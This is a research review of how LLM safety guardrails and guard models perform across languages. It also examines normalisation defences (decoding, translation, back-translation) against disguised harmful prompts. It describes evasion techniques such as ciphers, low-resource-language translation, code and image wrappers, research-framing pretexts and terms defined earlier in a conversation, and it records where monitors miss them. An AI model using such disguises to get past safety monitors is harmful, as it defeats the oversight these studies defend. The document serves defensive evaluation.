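A higher attack success rate in Swahili could mean that the model is weaker in Swahili, that Swahili is hard for every model, or that a few prompts were translated badly. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes. They gave 315 harmful prompts in 10 languages to 16 chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most models at four levels of output randomness, which made 61 configurations, and collected ten replies per prompt, for a total of 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. On a sample of 300, it agreed with one human evaluator 93% of the time and with another 97% of the time about whether a reply was safe.

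Their statistical model comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. The probability that configuration $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the configuration's general robustness, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language. The parameter $\beta_i$ is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty of the language for all configurations, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The parameter $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

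Suppose $\alpha_i$ is 1 and robustness exceeds difficulty by 2 in English, which gives an 88% chance of a safe response. If another language adds 0.5 to the difficulty and a poor fit between the prompt and that language adds 1, the chance falls to 62%. The model estimates how much of that fall each term explains, which the raw rate does not show.

Raising $\gamma_L$ and lowering every $\tau_{iL}$ by the same amount would leave the predictions unchanged, so the data alone can't determine these values. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and kept their $\tau_{iL}$ close to zero. The split between $\gamma_L$ and $\tau_{iL}$ thus depends partly on that choice.

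### Models that did worse in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the share of unsafe answers was highest in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Many of them are the same model at different settings. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, 6 of the 16 models were worst in English. OpenAI's models were often worst in Swahili or Javanese.

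The reversal is large in Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22% of the English prompts and 12% of the Bengali ones. No configuration from DeepSeek or Anthropic exceeded 4.4% over all ten languages, so their reversals probably involve few responses. Grok's lower rate in Bengali doesn't seem to come from failing to understand the prompts. Signs of misunderstanding appeared in less than 1% of its Bengali replies and about 4% of its Javanese ones, and excluding those replies changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point in each language.

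On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were worst in English, including eight more from OpenAI and eight fewer from Grok than on the first set. The reversal therefore appears in both sets, but which models show it evidently depends on the prompts.

Translation errors explain some of the most extreme results. Native speakers rated 4% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations poor or unintelligible and another 7% noticeably flawed. In one Bengali prompt, a word for illegal drugs had become a word for medicine. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau_{iL}$, but bad translations were overrepresented among the highest values. Similar mistranslations would distort tests of monitors too.

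### Do guard models recognise harm in other languages?

A guard model trained mainly on English can do very badly in other languages. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested DuoGuard, a small guard model whose developers had evaluated it on four widely used languages. It caught 93% of the toxic texts in an English collection, but only 9% in a Thai one and under 1% in a Ukrainian one. The collections also differ in ways other than language, but those differences are probably too small to explain a gap this large.

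Kumar and colleagues built PolyGuard for 17 languages by translating WildGuard's English training data and adding real conversations between people and chatbots. To check whether the labels still applied after translation, they had three annotators judge the English and translated versions of 50 items in each language. The majority labels for the two versions almost always matched, with an agreement score of 0.94 out of 1. The annotators agreed with one another much less, scoring 0.46. Whether a text counted as harmful therefore depended far more on the annotator than on the language.

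The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares guards language by language. Qwen3Guard labels texts as safe, unsafe or "controversial", and it counts controversial texts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, first for a set of toxic prompts and then for chat model responses. The third column averages the scores for 30 languages other than the ten that the report lists separately.

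| Guard model | English prompts | Arabic prompts | Prompts, 30 other languages | English responses | Arabic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 | 74.5 | 44.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 43.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 62.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 78.4 | 77.2 |
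| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 43.5 | 43.9 | 78.9 | 77.5 |

WildGuard has one of the best scores on English prompts and by far the worst on Arabic ones. Llama Guard 3 scores about the same on prompts in every language, but only because its English score is already low. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard in strict mode lose much less than WildGuard, and on responses they do about as well in Arabic as in English.

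Multilingual training data probably explains most of this advantage. *CultureGuard* (2025) compares two guards built on the same base model. The one trained on multilingual data had an average F1 of 82 across languages, compared with 64 for the one trained on English data. A guard can still do fairly well in languages that make up little of its training data. About 6% of Qwen3Guard's training data is in languages outside its 13 most common ones, yet in strict mode it scored 83.9 on the 30 other languages.

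Comparing Qwen3Guard's two modes also suggests how language affects its verdicts. In loose mode, its score on prompts falls from 74.8 in English to 43.5 in Arabic, while in strict mode it falls by less than four points. If nearly all of its flags are correct, these scores imply that it labelled about 60% of the toxic English prompts "unsafe" but only 28% of the Arabic ones. It labelled most of the rest "controversial". The model seems to understand the Arabic prompts but rate them as less severe, so a different cut-off for each language might fix much of the drop.

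### Are there more false alarms in other languages?

F1 is a poor guide to false alarms. A guard that flags everything scores 67 on a test set where half the items are harmful, and 89 where 80% are. *Exstill* (2026), a paper mainly about a processor chip for language models, introduces a multilingual guard, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, whose detection score is within a point of Qwen3Guard 4B's. Yet on one measure of false alarms, the new guard flagged 9.8% of harmless items, less than half of Qwen3Guard 4B's rate.

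A guard can also treat an unfamiliar script as a sign of harm, which is monitor A's error. The training data for an early version of the guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) included translated harmful texts but no translated harmless ones. That version rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report both recall and false-positive rates for a multilingual test in *BabelSafe*. They drew up rules from the AI regulations and policies of 13 jurisdictions and had language models write requests in each jurisdiction's language, without translation. There are two kinds of request. Direct requests plainly break or respect a rule. Refined requests put the same kind of content in the form of professional or bureaucratic enquiries with local detail. The table gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

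| Guard model | Direct requests | Refined requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 67% / 22% | 21% / 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% / 3% | 3% / 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46% / 46% | 47% / 45% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% |

Llama Guard 3 1B flagged harmless requests about as often as harmful ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. PolyGuard caught more of the direct requests than Qwen3Guard but also flagged over three times as many harmless ones.

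These figures do not isolate the effect of language because they pool all 13 language settings, including English. Many of the low rates may reflect different policies, since most guards applied their own categories of harm, while gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each request. But the languages and rules are the same in both columns, so they cannot explain why Qwen3Guard's recall fell from 44% to 4%. The official-sounding presentation probably explains the drop, although some refined requests may also be less clearly harmful. Human annotators agreed with 82% of the labels on average.

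We have good evidence that guards differ greatly in how much harmful content they catch outside English, but much weaker evidence about which languages produce the most false alarms. A convincing test would run guards on harmless texts matched across languages and report the false-positive rate for each language.

### The same action with a translated request

Demirkiran and Ernstberger built such a controlled comparison for monitors of AI agents. Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, contains 1,220 tool calls, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, that agents proposed while doing banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The calls come from 589 task records, which use only 58 different user requests.

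The researchers translated only the requests, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They left file names, addresses and amounts unchanged, along with the record of the task, the proposed call and its label. If the translation is faithful, the correct verdict can't have changed.

Two controls help rule out explanations other than the change of language. The first, a placebo, changed only blank spaces. The second used six English versions of the request: one had typos, a language model rewrote four in different styles, and a person rewrote one. The placebo alone changed 12.7% of the verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, the noisiest monitor.

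The study covers 19 guards, including a control version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that never received the request. Most are prompted monitors, and four are fine-tuned to judge agents' actions.

For the nine usable guards below 13 billion parameters, the flip rate exceeded the placebo rate by an average of 1.5 percentage points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. Rewording in English had less effect. No general model's average flip rate across the six versions exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 points.

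One guard, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, accounts for much of the rise towards rarer languages among the five general models in this group. The other four show a smaller rise, with an average increase of about 1 point in French and German and 1.9 points in Amharic.

Rarity may not be the only cause. Amharic is the only one of the five languages that doesn't use the Latin alphabet, and its translations were harder to check. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so the researchers checked those translations using two AI judges and by translating them back into English. The main judge accepted 57 of the 58 Swahili requests but only 51 of the Amharic ones. Four Amharic requests needed correcting, including one in which "highest-rated" had become "highly rated".

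### Missed attacks and blocked work

A flipped verdict can be a missed attack, a blocked harmless action or a corrected error. This table shows how many percentage points the false-positive rate and recall changed from the original English.

| Guard | False positives: German | Turkish | Amharic | Recall: German | Turkish | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +4.7 | +4.1 | +5.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
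| Gemma 4 26B (self-hosted) | +0.6 | +2.4 | +3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −3.1 | −4.3 | −7.4 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | −7.6 | −3.8 | −3.8 | −0.9 | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.1 | +0.5 | not tested | −0.2 | −0.4 | not tested |

Demirkiran and Ernstberger report that the type of error tended to vary with model size. Several open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters blocked more harmless actions when the request was in a language other than English, while every statistically significant drop in recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest drop was in Nemotron Nano 9B, which caught 54% of unsafe actions in English and about 47% in Amharic.

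However, the apparent effect of size may come from how readily each guard blocks. The mid-sized models blocked about a third of harmless actions in English and caught at least 97% of unsafe ones. A guard that blocks this readily can become less confident that many actions are unsafe and still block them. Every guard whose recall fell significantly caught less than 90% of unsafe actions in English. Some small guards lost no recall. Qwen 3.5 4B, for example, caught 99% of unsafe actions in English and at least that share in every other language, though it also blocked 37% of harmless actions. Testing whether size itself matters would require setting all the guards to the same false-positive rate in English.

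The four purpose-built guards were the least stable. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% under the placebo. Yet it became slightly more accurate, because it blocked 44% of harmless actions in English and fewer in every other language, with no significant loss of recall. A high flip rate therefore shows that language affects a guard's verdicts, but not that the new verdicts are worse.

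### A few requests account for much of the change

The changes were also concentrated in a few requests. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the 26 actions related to one request for a highly rated hotel in Paris, but 92% when the request was in Turkish. That request accounts for about 21 of the guard's roughly 113 changed verdicts in Turkish. Long requests that list multiple tasks caused trouble for several guards.

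The effective sample is therefore closer to 58 requests than to 1,220 actions. The researchers treated the 589 task records as independent when calculating their error margins, which they acknowledge are probably too narrow. The broad pattern across guards is more reliable than any single shift of two or three points.

A later analysis suggests two reasons the verdicts changed. An agent often restates the request in its notes, and in this benchmark those notes stay in English. TS-Guard and Nemotron Nano 9B changed more verdicts where the notes restated the request, perhaps because the notes and the request were no longer in the same language. Nemotron 3.5 and Gemma 4 26B changed more verdicts where the notes did not restate the request, perhaps because they are more likely to flag a request simply for not being in English.

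If the mismatch is a cause, the test may exaggerate the problem for some users. An agent that receives a Turkish request might also write its notes in Turkish, which would avoid the mismatch. An agent that always takes notes in English would create the same mismatch in real use. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not test any remedy, such as translating the request into English before passing it to the guard.

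### Why the strongest guard's stability is ambiguous

The most capable models hardly changed their verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate was at most 1.1 points above its placebo rate, and neither of its error rates changed significantly. GLM 5.2's only significant change was a 1.1-point fall in false positives in French. But the study tested these two models only in German, French and Turkish, so it doesn't show how they handle the two rarest languages, where smaller guards had the most trouble.

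Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate guard in the study, with a recall of 97.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. It was tested in all five languages, and its verdicts did not change in any of them. However, the control version, which was not given the request, gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons on the original wording, so the unchanged verdicts are not good evidence that the guard understands requests in Amharic as well as in English.

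Gemini may have understood every request but gained no information from it, or it may have ignored the requests. The results fit both explanations. The task record usually contains enough to judge the action, since in about 60% of cases it repeats most of the request's important words. A guard that relies on the record can't be misled by the language of the request, but its stability isn't evidence that it understands that language.

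The difference matters when the verdict depends on the request, as it can with a command to delete a folder. To test whether Gemini can use a request in Amharic, the benchmark would need pairs of cases with the same record and proposed action, where only one of the two users asked for the action.

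## Does it help to normalise text before classifying it?

A guard that classifies plain English well may fail on Amharic or a cipher, so an operator can try converting each message to plain English first. This can help if the guard can't read the original text, but not if it can read the text and still doesn't flag it. Tests so far suggest that normalisation works very well on encodings the designer expected and much less well on text that requires interpretation. It can also increase false alarms, by an amount that varies a lot between guards.

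### The procedure

A full version has five steps:

1. Look for signs of a transformation, such as a foreign language, a mixture of alphabets or a long string that contains no words.
2. Decode the text, translate it, or replace unusual characters with ordinary ones.
3. Repeat both steps on the result until nothing changes.
4. Classify the original and every recovered version.
5. Act on the highest score.

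If $x_0$ is the original text, $N$ the conversion and $m$ the monitor's score, then

$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t), \qquad \text{score} = \max_t\, m(x_t)$$

Text may need more than one pass of normalisation because one disguise can hide another. Suppose someone uses look-alike letters to write a German sentence about train times. A translator may not recognise the words. The first pass restores the letters, and the second translates the sentence. The third changes nothing, so the process stops. The original text stays in the comparison because a conversion can lose information or turn ordinary text into nonsense.

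Published systems usually implement only part of this. Several convert the text once and classify only the result.

### What several checks cost

Each extra version gives the guard another chance to flag a harmless message. If each of $k$ independent checks has a false-positive rate of $f$, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-f)^k$. With five checks at 1%, that is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

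To keep the total at 1%, the operator would need a cut-off strict enough to hold each check to about 0.2%, so the guard would miss more harm in every version.

In practice, the checks tend to make the same mistakes, because they run on versions of the same message and often use the same guard. If a question about the history of explosives triggers a false alarm, its paraphrase probably will too, but that still counts as only one wrongly blocked message. Suppose 1% of harmless messages are borderline, and each check flags 60% of those and about 0.4% of the rest. Each check still has a false-positive rate of 1%, but five checks together flag about 3% of harmless messages. If all five always agreed, the total would stay at 1%.

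Classifying every possible decoding of a message can cause many false alarms. A letter-shift cipher has 25 possible shifts, so checking them all plus the original text takes 26 checks. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, 23% of harmless messages would be flagged. A decoder should therefore keep only the most plausible reading.

Most messages need only one check, because the first step finds nothing to convert. If 2% of harmless messages trigger four extra checks, the overall false-alarm rate rises only from 1% to about 1.1%. But the extra false alarms are all in that 2%, which comes mostly from people writing in other languages or pasting in code and data.

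### Decoding expected encodings

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of decoding in *DecipherGuard*. They applied ten published disguises to 1,879 harmful prompts and added 2,000 harmless ones, for a total of over 22,000 prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 81.6% of the harmful prompts in plain form but only 57.5% of the disguised ones.

DecipherGuard adds a deciphering layer and light fine-tuning to Llama Guard. The layer handles three of the ten disguises: a standard text encoding, a letter-shift cipher and translation into Zulu. It first tries to decode the standard encoding. If that fails, it checks whether the text is in Zulu and, if so, sends it to Google Translate. Otherwise it tries each letter shift until a language detector recognises English. The fine-tuning leaves Llama Guard's own parameters unchanged and trains about 4 million new ones, roughly 0.05% of the total.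 It used 940 disguised prompts and took 58 minutes.

Yang and colleagues also tested each addition separately. They report the geometric mean of recall and the share of harmless prompts allowed through, from which we can calculate the false-positive rates.

| Version | Recall, disguised prompts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.7% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.2% | 0.1% |
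| With fine-tuning | 92.3% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.1% | 1.1% |

Decoding alone adds 18.6 points and fine-tuning alone adds 34.7, but together they add only 36.4 because they catch many of the same prompts. Once the guard is fine-tuned, decoding adds 1.7 points. Averaged over the two possible orders of adding them, decoding accounts for about 28% of the combined gain and fine-tuning for 72%.

That split makes decoding look less effective than it is, because decoding could help with only three of the ten disguises. Without decoding, Llama Guard caught an average of 13% of harmful prompts in those three. If decoding didn't affect the other seven, it raised that average to about 75%, not far below the 82% for plain text.

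The gain from fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Even if the fine-tuned guard caught every prompt in the other seven disguises, its overall recall of 92.3% means it flagged at least 74% of the encoded and Zulu prompts without any decoding. An hour of training on 940 examples is unlikely to have taught it to read a cipher. All of those examples were harmful, so the guard may have learned to treat encoded text as unsafe, which is the error monitor A made. The test couldn't reveal this because all the harmless prompts were ordinary English instructions. A guard given the decoded text could at least classify it by its content.

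Decoding had an even larger effect in *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026). This guard converts a prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers meant to represent its meaning, and a small classifier turns the embedding into a score. The embedding of an encoded prompt looks much like that of harmless text, so the guard decodes the prompt first. It caught 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts without decoding and all 100 with it. Decoding raised the average score from 0.09 to 0.63, above the cut-off of 0.25.

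Ahmed and colleagues tested no harmless encoded prompts either. Their system adds a marker word to whatever it decodes, and the marker itself might raise the score. Their published detection rule matches any four letters or digits in a row, including the word "cake", so a working detector must also check that the decoded result is readable.

### Paraphrasing, and guessing the request from the reply

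Paraphrasing is an older form of normalisation. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested it against a then-new attack that used computed strings of gibberish to make chat models comply with harmful requests. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt, expecting this to remove the gibberish but keep the request. Paraphrasing worked well in most settings but sometimes made the chat model's answers worse, so they recommended using it only on prompts that a separate detector flags as suspicious.

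A paraphrase of a well-written disguise is often just another well-written disguise. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, proposed ignoring the prompt's wording and working from the reply:

1. The chat model writes a reply but does not show it to the user.
2. A second model reads only the reply and guesses what request it answers.
3. The chat model receives the guessed request.
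4. If the chat model refuses the guess, the system also refuses the original request.

The guess tends to be blunt because the person who disguised the request didn't write the reply. The table shows how often three kinds of attack failed against the chat model Vicuna 13B on 50 harmful requests.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed gibberish | 8% | 84% | 98% |
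| Readable prompts found by automated search | 4% | 30% | 96% |
| Prompts revised repeatedly against the defended system | 8% | 4% | 56% |

Paraphrasing worked well against gibberish but poorly against readable text, especially when the attacker could try again. The scoring was lenient to every defence, because it counted a reply as a successful defence unless GPT-4 rated it 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. These rates measure a chat model's refusals rather than a monitor's verdicts. A monitor could instead classify the guessed request, which would make it similar to the exchange classifier.

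Back-translation can cause false alarms when the guess is wrong, particularly since Wang and colleagues told the second model to choose the most harmful possibility. They therefore check whether the guess fits the reply. If $s'$ is the guessed request and $o_1$ to $o_N$ are the first tokens of the reply, they calculate

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(o_i \mid s', o_1, \dots, o_{i-1})$$

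and ignore the guess if $\ell$ is below −2. This recovered part of the cost. Vicuna's average score for ordinary answers was 6.80 out of 10 with no defence, 6.11 with back-translation and no filter, and 6.34 with the filter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not handle ciphers, since a reply in cipher may give the second model nothing it can read.

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, found that rewriting emotionally styled requests in a neutral tone reduced harmful answers from all 16 chat models they tested.

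### Translating into English first

Translating text into English before classifying it may help because classifiers are usually best in English, and translators cover more languages than safety training data does. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, tested this on posts and comments in 17 languages that people had labelled as toxic or not. It compared the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best classifier that read the original language directly. Translation had a higher AUROC in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifiers had not been trained on similar data, and in three of seven when they had.

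The comparison somewhat favours translation, because the researchers took the best result from several combinations of translator and English classifier, while some languages had only one or two direct classifiers. Translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when both methods used the same multilingual classifier. The classifiers were older and smaller than current guard models, and the posts were ordinary toxic text that had not been deliberately disguised.

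Translation tended to help more in languages with plenty of text online, such as German and Spanish, and less where translators are weak, so it may widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages. However, it did seem to help a general model prompted to act as a monitor in low-resource languages. Llama 3.1 8B judged toxicity more accurately after translation in six of seven such languages.

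A language model can refuse to translate toxic text, so the classifier receives the refusal instead of a translation. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on translation reduced its refusals in every language and improved detection in 11 of 17, though it could make detection worse in low-resource languages. An operator could also treat a refusal as a reason to examine the original text more closely.

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a complete system of this kind in *X-Guard*. It detects the language, translates anything that isn't English and passes the result to a 3-billion-parameter guard. They suspected that ordinary translation models had been trained on little harmful text, so they trained theirs on translations of chat model responses, many of them harmful. They tested the system on the same 500 responses in 132 languages. Accuracy was 97.2% in English but averaged 70.4% across all 132. The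 guard always receives English, so the drop in accuracy must come almost entirely from translation, and they traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

The losses extended to widely spoken languages, with accuracy of about 70% in French and Spanish. Compared with Llama Guard 3 8B, which read the original text, X-Guard was 1 to 12 points more accurate in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai, but 7 to 17 points less accurate in French, Italian and Spanish. It was also more accurate on 100 prompts that mixed several languages (83% against 62%), probably because it translates each part separately.

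The alternative is a guard that classifies text in many languages directly. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 89 out of 100 for its 8-billion-parameter guard on two multilingual sets of prompts, without translation. We don't yet have a good test of whether translation would improve a recent multilingual guard like this one. It would probably help most where the translator handles the language much better than the guard does. This fits DecipherGuard's results for Zulu, where recall rose from 33% to 76%, though fine-tuning also contributed to that gain.

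### When rewriting removes the harm

Decoding a known cipher recovers the exact text, but a language model that paraphrases or summarises can leave out the part that matters. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss and tested the usual remedy of classifying the original text as well.

One study disguised 100 harmful requests in 11 ways. Five used text, including formal logic, a standard encoding and computer code, and six placed the text inside an image. The chat model transcribed any image and restated the request in plain language. A guard then classified the restatement. In the fullest version of this method, the guard also checked the text from before the restatement, and blocked the request if it flagged either one.

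The table shows each guard at three stages: alone, with only the restated request, and with both texts. Attack success is the share of the 100 requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one disguise. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was the chat model.

| Guard model | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% → 68% → 43% | 48% → 62% → 83% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 75% → 68% → 50% | 49% → 62% → 83% |
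| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 84% → 71% → 63% | 65% → 59% → 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% → 78% → 49% | 29% → 33% → 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% → 81% → 58% | 44% → 47% → 62% |

Classifying only the restated request helped some guards but made Llama Guard 3 worse. Checking both the original and restated requests reduced attack success for all five guards with both chat models. It also raised refusals of harmless requests in all ten combinations, by 1 to 26 points.

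These refusal rates are far higher than an operator would see in ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests come from a collection built to provoke unnecessary refusals. The chat model refused 26% of them even without a guard. The attack success rates are also high because an attack counts as successful if any one of 11 attempts works. The average success rate for a single disguise was about a quarter as high. Still, none of the 30 combinations of guard, chat model and method brought attack success down to 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of these harmless requests.

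Normalisation made Llama Guard 3 worse mainly on requests disguised as code. It blocked 94% of harmful requests written as code, but only 21% after the chat model had restated them. It also blocked 94% of the same requests in plain language, so the restatements had evidently lost much of the harmful content. But part of its success on code was a reaction to form, since it flagged 61% of harmless requests in the same code wrapper, compared with 10% in plain text.

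In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested copying a text separately from rewriting it. For disguises that use images, they gave WildGuard an exact transcription, a paraphrase of the transcription, or a restatement of the underlying request.

| Text given to WildGuard | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 92% | 69% | 23 points |
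| Paraphrase | 42% | 46% | −4 points |
| Restated request | 69% | 48% | 21 points |

After paraphrasing, WildGuard could no longer tell harmful requests from these deliberately difficult harmless ones, partly because so much of the original wording was lost. Transcription kept about 80% of the original request's content words, restatement kept 40% and paraphrasing kept 25%. Operators should therefore prefer the conversion that changes the text least, and use exact decoding where available.

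The increase in false positives when a guard can read more text also depends on the guard. Transcribing the images led Llama Guard 3 to block 70 percentage points more of the harmful requests and only 9 points more of the harmless ones. For WildGuard, the increases were 84 and 69 points. The choice of guard may therefore matter as much as the choice of decoder.

### Encodings that the decoder doesn't know

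DecipherGuard was tested only on the three encodings its decoders cover, so we can learn little from its results about other encodings. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a normalising filter stopped every encoding its designers had planned for, but one they had deliberately left out succeeded in a third of trials.

One way to avoid depending on a fixed list is to use a general language model as the decoder, as Zhang and colleagues did. Using the monitored chat model itself has a further advantage, because a model that understands a disguised request well enough to answer it can often restate it too. But its restatements are imperfect. Across nine of the disguises, guards blocked 61% to 76% of the restated requests, compared with 97% of the plain ones.

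Another option is to detect encoded text without decoding it, as Zychlinski and Kainan do, and then either ask the user to rephrase or send the message to a stronger monitor.

### Meanings set earlier in the conversation

A user might write, "From now on, 'the usual' means a return ticket from Leeds to York," and ten messages later ask the model to book the usual. The later message doesn't look encoded, and no decoder could recover its meaning from that message alone. A user could give a harmless phrase a harmful meaning in the same way.

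In principle, the system can normalise the whole conversation and replace each agreed term with its definition. It would have to recognise definitions, track changes to them and repeat this as the conversation grows. The published tests don't show how well this works, because Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks spread over several messages and Ahmed and colleagues leave them for future work. Back-translation doesn't rely on the wording of the request, so it may help if the reply spells out what the agreed term means.

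### Figurative language and false pretexts

Normalisation has nothing to decode in a metaphor or a false pretext, because both are already in plain language. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the successful attacks from a 2024 security contest into four classes. Normalisation neutralises the three classes that change how the text is written, but it does not stop the fourth, which persuades the model that a request belongs to a legitimate test.

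*Reflex-Guard* has the same gap. At its normal cut-off, it caught none of 60 harmful requests presented as research or education, with scores averaging 0.05. Ahmed and colleagues suggest lowering the cut-off to 0.03 for prompts framed this way. They report that this caught all 60 and flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts. The lack of false positives is hard to reconcile with their main results, which imply that the same classifier flags about 5% of harmless prompts even at the much higher cut-off of 0.25. A lower cut-off for research framing would also affect real researchers and teachers most.

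Back-translation is a better defence against figurative requests, because a chat model that answers a metaphor often has to state what it took the metaphor to mean. It will work less well if the model answers in the same figurative style. A paraphraser could also try to state the request's literal meaning, but it would have to interpret the text correctly, which is the task the guard is failing at.

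### Delay

Software can decode a known encoding quickly. DecipherGuard's deciphering layer raised the median time per prompt from 333 to 371 milliseconds, or 11%, and almost all of the increase came from trying the letter shifts. The published figure of half a millisecond for handling Zulu doesn't show how long a user would wait for a translation, because it is a median over all the prompts, and fewer than a tenth of them were in Zulu.

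Methods that call a language model are much slower. The system in *Blind, Not Weak* took 1.9 times as long as a guard alone. Back-translation roughly doubled the time for ordinary requests, from 42 to 87 seconds on Wang and colleagues' hardware. They cut this to 50 seconds by stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to see whether it is a refusal.

Operators can limit the delay by running a fast detector on every message and the slow conversion only on the few it flags, much as Cunningham and colleagues do with their two classifiers. However, any message the detector misses is not converted. A detector can easily spot Zulu or a long string without words, but it has few signs to detect when a request is a well-written story.

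## Does training on disguised examples teach meaning or only more forms?

Developers can train a monitor to classify disguised text directly, rather than undoing the disguise first. In this form of data augmentation, they rewrite labelled examples as role-play, translations or encodings and add the rewrites to the training data with the original labels. This usually raises recall on the disguises it covers. It is much less clear whether the monitor then recognises the same content in forms absent from training, or still passes harmless text in the forms it has learned.

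### Why the harmless examples need the disguise too

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts and wants a monitor that works on poems. The table shows three ways to turn some of the texts into poems.

| Training set | Harmful: plain / verse | Harmless: plain / verse | Share of the verse that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful side only | 800 / 200 | 1,000 / 0 | 100% |
| Mostly the harmful side | 800 / 200 | 950 / 50 | 80% |
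| Both sides equally | 800 / 200 | 800 / 200 | 50% |

In the first set, the rule "verse is harmful" makes no mistakes on the poems, and it is much easier to learn than what the poems mean. A monitor that learns this rule becomes monitor A from the worked example. The 50 harmless poems in the second set are exceptions to the rule, but a poem there is still four times as likely to be harmful as harmless, so training still favors flagging any poem whose content the monitor can't classify. Verse carries no information about the label only in the third set.

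Even with equal numbers of harmful and harmless poems, the monitor can rely on some other difference between the two groups. If the harmless poems are all about spring and the harmful ones are all about weapons, it can sort them by topic. The safest approach is to pair each harmful text with a harmless one on the same topic and put both in the same disguise.

All the disguised prompts in DecipherGuard's fine-tuning data were harmful, so a monitor trained on them could learn to treat disguise itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless disguised prompts to balance the data would have removed that false clue, but balance alone doesn't teach a monitor anything about forms outside the training data.

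### The first Constitutional Classifiers

HaloGuard's developers took their general method from Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). The training data starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes the properties of household chemicals and the chemistry of baking. A language model without refusal training writes requests for each category and then replies to them, and another model filters out any refusals. The method then transforms the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions, applying known jailbreak techniques, or combining several of these. It also adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

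Adding training examples generated from the harmless categories improved robustness by over 40% compared with a version that already had the pool of ordinary text. This makes sense because Sharma and colleagues set the cut-offs to keep false positives below fixed limits. A classifier that can't reliably distinguish harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry needs a stricter cut-off to stay within those limits, so it misses more harmful text. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate also generally rose with the number of transformations used in training.

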